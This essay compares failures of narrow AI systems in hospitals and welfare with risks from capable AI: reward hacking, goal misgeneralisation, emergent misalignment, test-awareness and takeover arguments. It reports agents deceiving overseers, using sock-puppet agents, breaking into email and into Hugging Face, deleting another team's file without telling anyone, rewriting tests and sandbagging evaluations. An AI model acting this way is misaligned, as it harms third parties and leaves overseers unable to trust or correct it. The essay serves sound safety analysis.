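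In an interview a week later, summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The two figures are compatible, because a system that could overthrow a government might not do so. He also thought that no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. These numbers are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check a 10% forecast against. A hospital, by contrast, can check whether 10% of the patients with a score of 0.1 turn out to have an infection.

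*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's argument that training rewards models for getting high scores, which is different from wanting to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His example came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete its task. When a person stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, had a second agent pose as an ordinary user who supported the request, and broke into the email of the code's maintainer.

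Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. Alignment is only one of the defences they favour, and they think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

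They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could sharply speed up progress. But they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

All three have also studied present systems. Bommasani led the study of pymetrics' hiring tests, and Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the case against predictive optimisation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already said they were moving from near-term effects to the medium term, which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting.

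Evidence from hospitals offers some support for their view of institutions. Three years after Epic released a much better sepsis model, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. But institutions can delay a change this way only if it needs their consent, and a takeover as Christiano defines it would not. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore cannot settle the main disagreement between the two positions, which is whether a very capable system could get around human institutions.

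### Are long-term worries still premature?

Ng's comparison with Mars and the objection by Raji and colleagues both relied partly on AI being weak at the time. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could write that hardly anyone disputed that loss of control was far off, but that is no longer true. An agent that deceives a person and breaks into an email account to finish its task can get around obstacles to its objective, including in ways its designers would have forbidden. Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt that superintelligence will overturn everything at once, do not base their case on AI being weak.

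Progress has also weakened Ng's claim that nobody can work productively on the problem yet. Researchers can now use tests to provoke capable systems into deceiving their overseers, and then try to prevent it, rather than having to imagine how such deception might happen.

The point about priorities that Raji and colleagues cared about most still holds. Better general models do not fix a bad prediction target or a careless rule about who loses benefits, and people still suffer from both. But near-term and long-term work have become harder to separate. In 2026, testers caught Claude giving voters outdated rules, and other testers caught an agent built on Claude deceiving a software maintainer. The old labels would make the first a near-term problem and the second a long-term one, but the same company has to fix both in the same family of models.

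## How far lessons from narrow systems apply to more capable ones

Three failures of narrow systems have close counterparts in more capable AI. A poor prediction target resembles a reward that an AI agent can game, and a shortcut resembles a goal that generalises wrongly. Nurses or caseworkers who trust a system too much resemble supervisors who cannot check an AI's work. Each comparison is limited in a different way.

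### Bad targets and gamed rewards

Developers train many capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. Reward hacking, or reward gaming, means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

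The reward for an action a has two parts:

reward(a) = true value(a) + error(a)

The care-management algorithm had the same problem, because medical costs were an imperfect measure of medical need. But its error was already in past records, and a better forecast of costs could reproduce that error without enlarging it. An agent affects the error through its choice of action a, so training favours actions for which the error is large. Suppose an agent earns a point for each of 100 tests that a program passes. Repairing the program without changing the tests earns 90 points. An agent skilled enough to rewrite the tests can earn 100 and leave the program broken.

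The two cases also differ in whether anyone stated the real aim. Nobody gave the care-management algorithm any information about its designers' aims beyond the cost figures. Rogero reprints results from a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated on a task in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added to the instructions, and 95% with a request to use methods the task's designer probably intended. None of the four added instructions brought the rate below 70%.

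Sometimes a failure seen in narrow systems reappears almost unchanged in more capable ones. OpenAI once rewarded a model for having a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher. The company then trained new models on such answers, and several of those models kept mentioning goblins. The reward was a poor proxy, and training on the answers it favoured created a feedback loop, much like the use of arrest records that sent patrols back to the same streets.

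### Shortcuts and goals that generalise wrongly

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key always helped. When the researchers supplied more keys than the chests required, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

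*CoinRun* (2023) gives a formal definition. Let R be the intended reward, E the training environments and E′ the new ones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if there is another reward R′ such that the agent's behaviour

- maximises R′ in both E and E′
- maximises R only in E.

In the example, R counts opened chests and R′ counts collected keys. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization can happen only if the training environments are too uniform or if some proxy correlates with the goal in training but not in use.

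Goal misgeneralisation and shortcuts arise under the same conditions, and Langosco and colleagues compare the two. More training data of the same kind helps with neither. The remedies are also related, as *CoinRun* has an agent learn several rewards that all fit its training, much as developers can train several copies of a kidney model to see where they disagree.

The pneumonia network ranked patients less well on X-rays from Indiana, and this loss of skill distinguishes its failure from goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reserves the term for systems that could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behave as if they had a different one. The definition covers any learning method, so the network is not excluded for being a predictor.

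This affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and then picks the result it rates highest. Improving the agent's predictions helps if they are poor, but if its ratings are wrong, better predictions take it more efficiently to the wrong result. Langosco and colleagues write that a capable agent pursuing the wrong result may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its skills to bring about very bad situations.

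### Supervisors who cannot check the work

Radiologists given wrong suggestions about mammograms could have caught the errors, and some did. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could plant errors and count how many the radiologists missed.

Supervisors of a more capable system may have neither advantage. Uesato, an AI researcher, is pessimistic about having people who speak no French supervise a model's answers to questions about French. He expects even less success if they have to judge the internal signals that neural networks pass to one another, because they would have no shared Latin roots or familiar grammar to help them. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano says the most likely world is one in which very few people understand the most important fields. Giving reviewers more time or telling them to be more careful would not help in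 that world.

Training can also make the problem worse when developers reward a model for work that people approve of, because they then also reward work that only looks good. In another early case that Rogero describes, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person judging the claw. A hospital's sepsis alert doesn't carry this risk because its developers train it on diagnoses, not on whether nurses find it convincing.

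Some lessons from hospitals and child protection offices should still apply to more capable systems. Reviewers did better when they had information the system lacked, and fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. Both methods work only if people can understand the evidence.

### Why passing a test proves less

A logistic regression cannot plan, recognise a test or act to prevent changes to its behaviour. Richard Ngo, in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), explains that narrow systems can do without such abilities because they can memorise rules of thumb for their domain. Tasks that last for weeks, or that arise in many settings, require a system to get more out of less data.

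Ordinary testing depends on these limits, because a test is informative only if a system behaves in use as it did in the test. A sepsis model's score is a function f(X) of the patient data X, so the same data produce the same score in a silent trial and on the ward. A capable model's behaviour is better written as f(X, c), where c is whatever the model has inferred about its situation, including whether someone is testing it.

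Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other tasks. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs. In real work the rate would be 5%, provided the agent never mistook real work for a test. Running ten times as many tests would make the 0.5% estimate more precise, but would not correct the gap between it and the real rate.

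Narrow systems can also behave differently in test and in use, as the kidney model in Toronto did when the image format changed. But such differences are accidental, and silent running exposed this one. A hospital can run a model silently by hiding its scores from nurses, which doesn't affect the next score. This is harder with an agent, because each step depends on what the last one did.

Some evidence suggests that this worry applies to existing models. OpenAI found that, late in training, some models reasoned so elaborately about what a test would reward that researchers could not always tell whether a model believed it was being tested. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes deceived its overseers, though less often than the earlier model o3. GPT-5 also sometimes deliberately did badly on tests to avoid having capabilities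 removed.

Agents can also affect things outside the test. A sepsis score can be badly wrong, but it cannot attack another company's computers, and Michigan's hospital could deal with its alerts by pausing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

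### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining a sepsis model on bad records only makes it worse at predicting sepsis, because it does nothing else. Training a general language model on bad examples of one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an unrequested and undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about unrelated matters, some of its answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice.

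GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none on the eight questions. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal when the user in the training examples had requested it for a computer security class, so the insecure code caused misalignment only when the request gave no innocent reason for it.

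These percentages depend on how researchers count misaligned answers, including the cut-offs they choose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used the same numbers of selected and preregistered questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. A second model scored every answer for coherence and alignment. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and classed the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

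*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice also causes it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This matters when fine-tuning a general model for one job, because mistakes in real data, such as a hospital's records, are more likely to be subtle. However, the experiment used deliberately wrong answers, while a hospital's records would mostly be right.

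Work from 2026 suggests that emergent misalignment is real but less uniform than it first seemed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies widely from question to question. A model's internal signals before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things directly. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, so that researchers don't blame the harmful content for changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

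*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its researchers also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to correct it almost at once. Most of that apparent correction came from a difference in answer length. After equalising the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. They suspect that surface features of the data also account for some of the reported effect.

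Researchers also disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model already contains. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that it erodes the internal structures built by earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews work suggesting that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment, and asks whether the spread is surprising given what the original model had learned.

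Cheating can spread in a similar way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on invented tasks in which cheating did little harm, then testing them on new kinds of task. Rogero reports a 2025 study in which Anthropic found that learning to cheat made a model much more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a test of only casual chats would have missed it. Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though Rogero cautions that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. This result fits the computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where training on the same code did no broad damage when the code had a legitimate purpose.

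### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test of cheating by 20 AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
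| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An agent given the job of shortening a hospital waiting list could fail in the same way by removing patients from it.

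Cheating rates vary widely even among Google's models, so cheating is not a fixed property of capable AI. But an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. The first model could be very risky for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

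Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. The experiments on cheating that spreads support this. Good behaviour on easy tasks is a less reliable guide, because a model may still misbehave on hard ones. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when an honest solution is within reach.

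Harm can also grow while the rate of cheating falls. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warns that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheated no more often. If the rate fell from 60% to 1% while the average damage per case grew a hundredfold, the expected damage per task would still rise by two-thirds.

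### Are easily measured goals dangerous without agency?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how ordinary proxies could lead to catastrophe. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as less crime. For a while people would notice the difference and improve the measures. Eventually the systems would become too complex for anyone to correct, and police systems would keep reported crime low by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

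Ngo objected that a narrow system could not hide police failures from journalists and survey researchers looking for them, because it would have to plan over months and anticipate how people would respond. A system that could do this would be a misaligned agent with general abilities, which is a different and more familiar worry. He also expected narrow tools such as search engines and translation software to improve people's control over the future, and thought governments would restrict tools that caused serious harm.

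Christiano replied that he had not meant to describe systems without agency. In his story, the systems understand the world well, but their developers proceed by trial and error, choosing systems by their results without understanding how they work. He put Facebook's news feed in the same class as a toaster. The feed may happen to increase political polarisation, but it doesn't select posts for that long-term effect, and improving it would not make it do so.

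Ngo and Christiano then disagreed about how capable systems would generalise from short tasks to long ones. Ngo distinguished the measurements developers use in training, which take few resources, from the more demanding ones they use to judge a system afterwards. A system never trained on the demanding measurements would have had little chance to learn to game them. He thought that training on many different instructions would probably teach a system to follow instructions in general. Christiano thought the system might equally well learn to do whatever people would rate highly, and that both kinds of system would look good for as long as anyone could check. Christiano put the chance of getting the intended result, if developers really tried, somewhere between 25% and 75%.

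Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument, and the two had fairly similar views on agency. Neither expected a system like the news feed to take control of the future merely by getting better at its job. But they were discussing catastrophes for humanity as a whole. Robodebt caused great harm with a division by 26, so a system can be dangerous to the people it affects without having agency.

### Preparation or false confidence

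Christiano and Stephen Casper disagreed about how much technical work on present systems helps with later ones. The comparison of mechanisms gives some support to both positions.

The case for learning from deployed systems is strongest where people choose the measure that a system optimises. The developers who predicted medical costs and those who reward an agent for passing tests made similar mistakes, and similar habits help against both, such as asking what would go wrong if the system met its target perfectly. Repairing the measure can also work. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, presents the study of cheating as useful for both making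 today's agents reliable and aligning advanced ones.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful models, even though developers describe their specifications as provisional. If so, mistakes made now will be harder to correct than developers expect.

The opposing view is that success with narrow systems leads people to trust the wrong evidence. A hospital that tests an alert, runs it silently and monitors it for years can reasonably rely on it. The same record would be much weaker evidence about a system that could recognise the tests. Christiano argues that a system seeking influence would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and might go on behaving well until misbehaving served it better. He also fears that developers who fix every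 small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

This is a good argument against treating a clean record as proof of safety, but a weaker one against learning from deployed systems at all. An organisation that cannot keep a sepsis alert accurate, or find out whether its staff read it, is unlikely to be able to oversee an agent that can recognise when it is being tested. Today's agents have also narrowed the gap between narrow systems and more capable ones. Researchers can already watch these agents cheat and measure whether a remedy works on harder tasks, which experience with sepsis scores could not have shown. They cannot yet test a remedy on a system capable enough to defeat it without their noticing.
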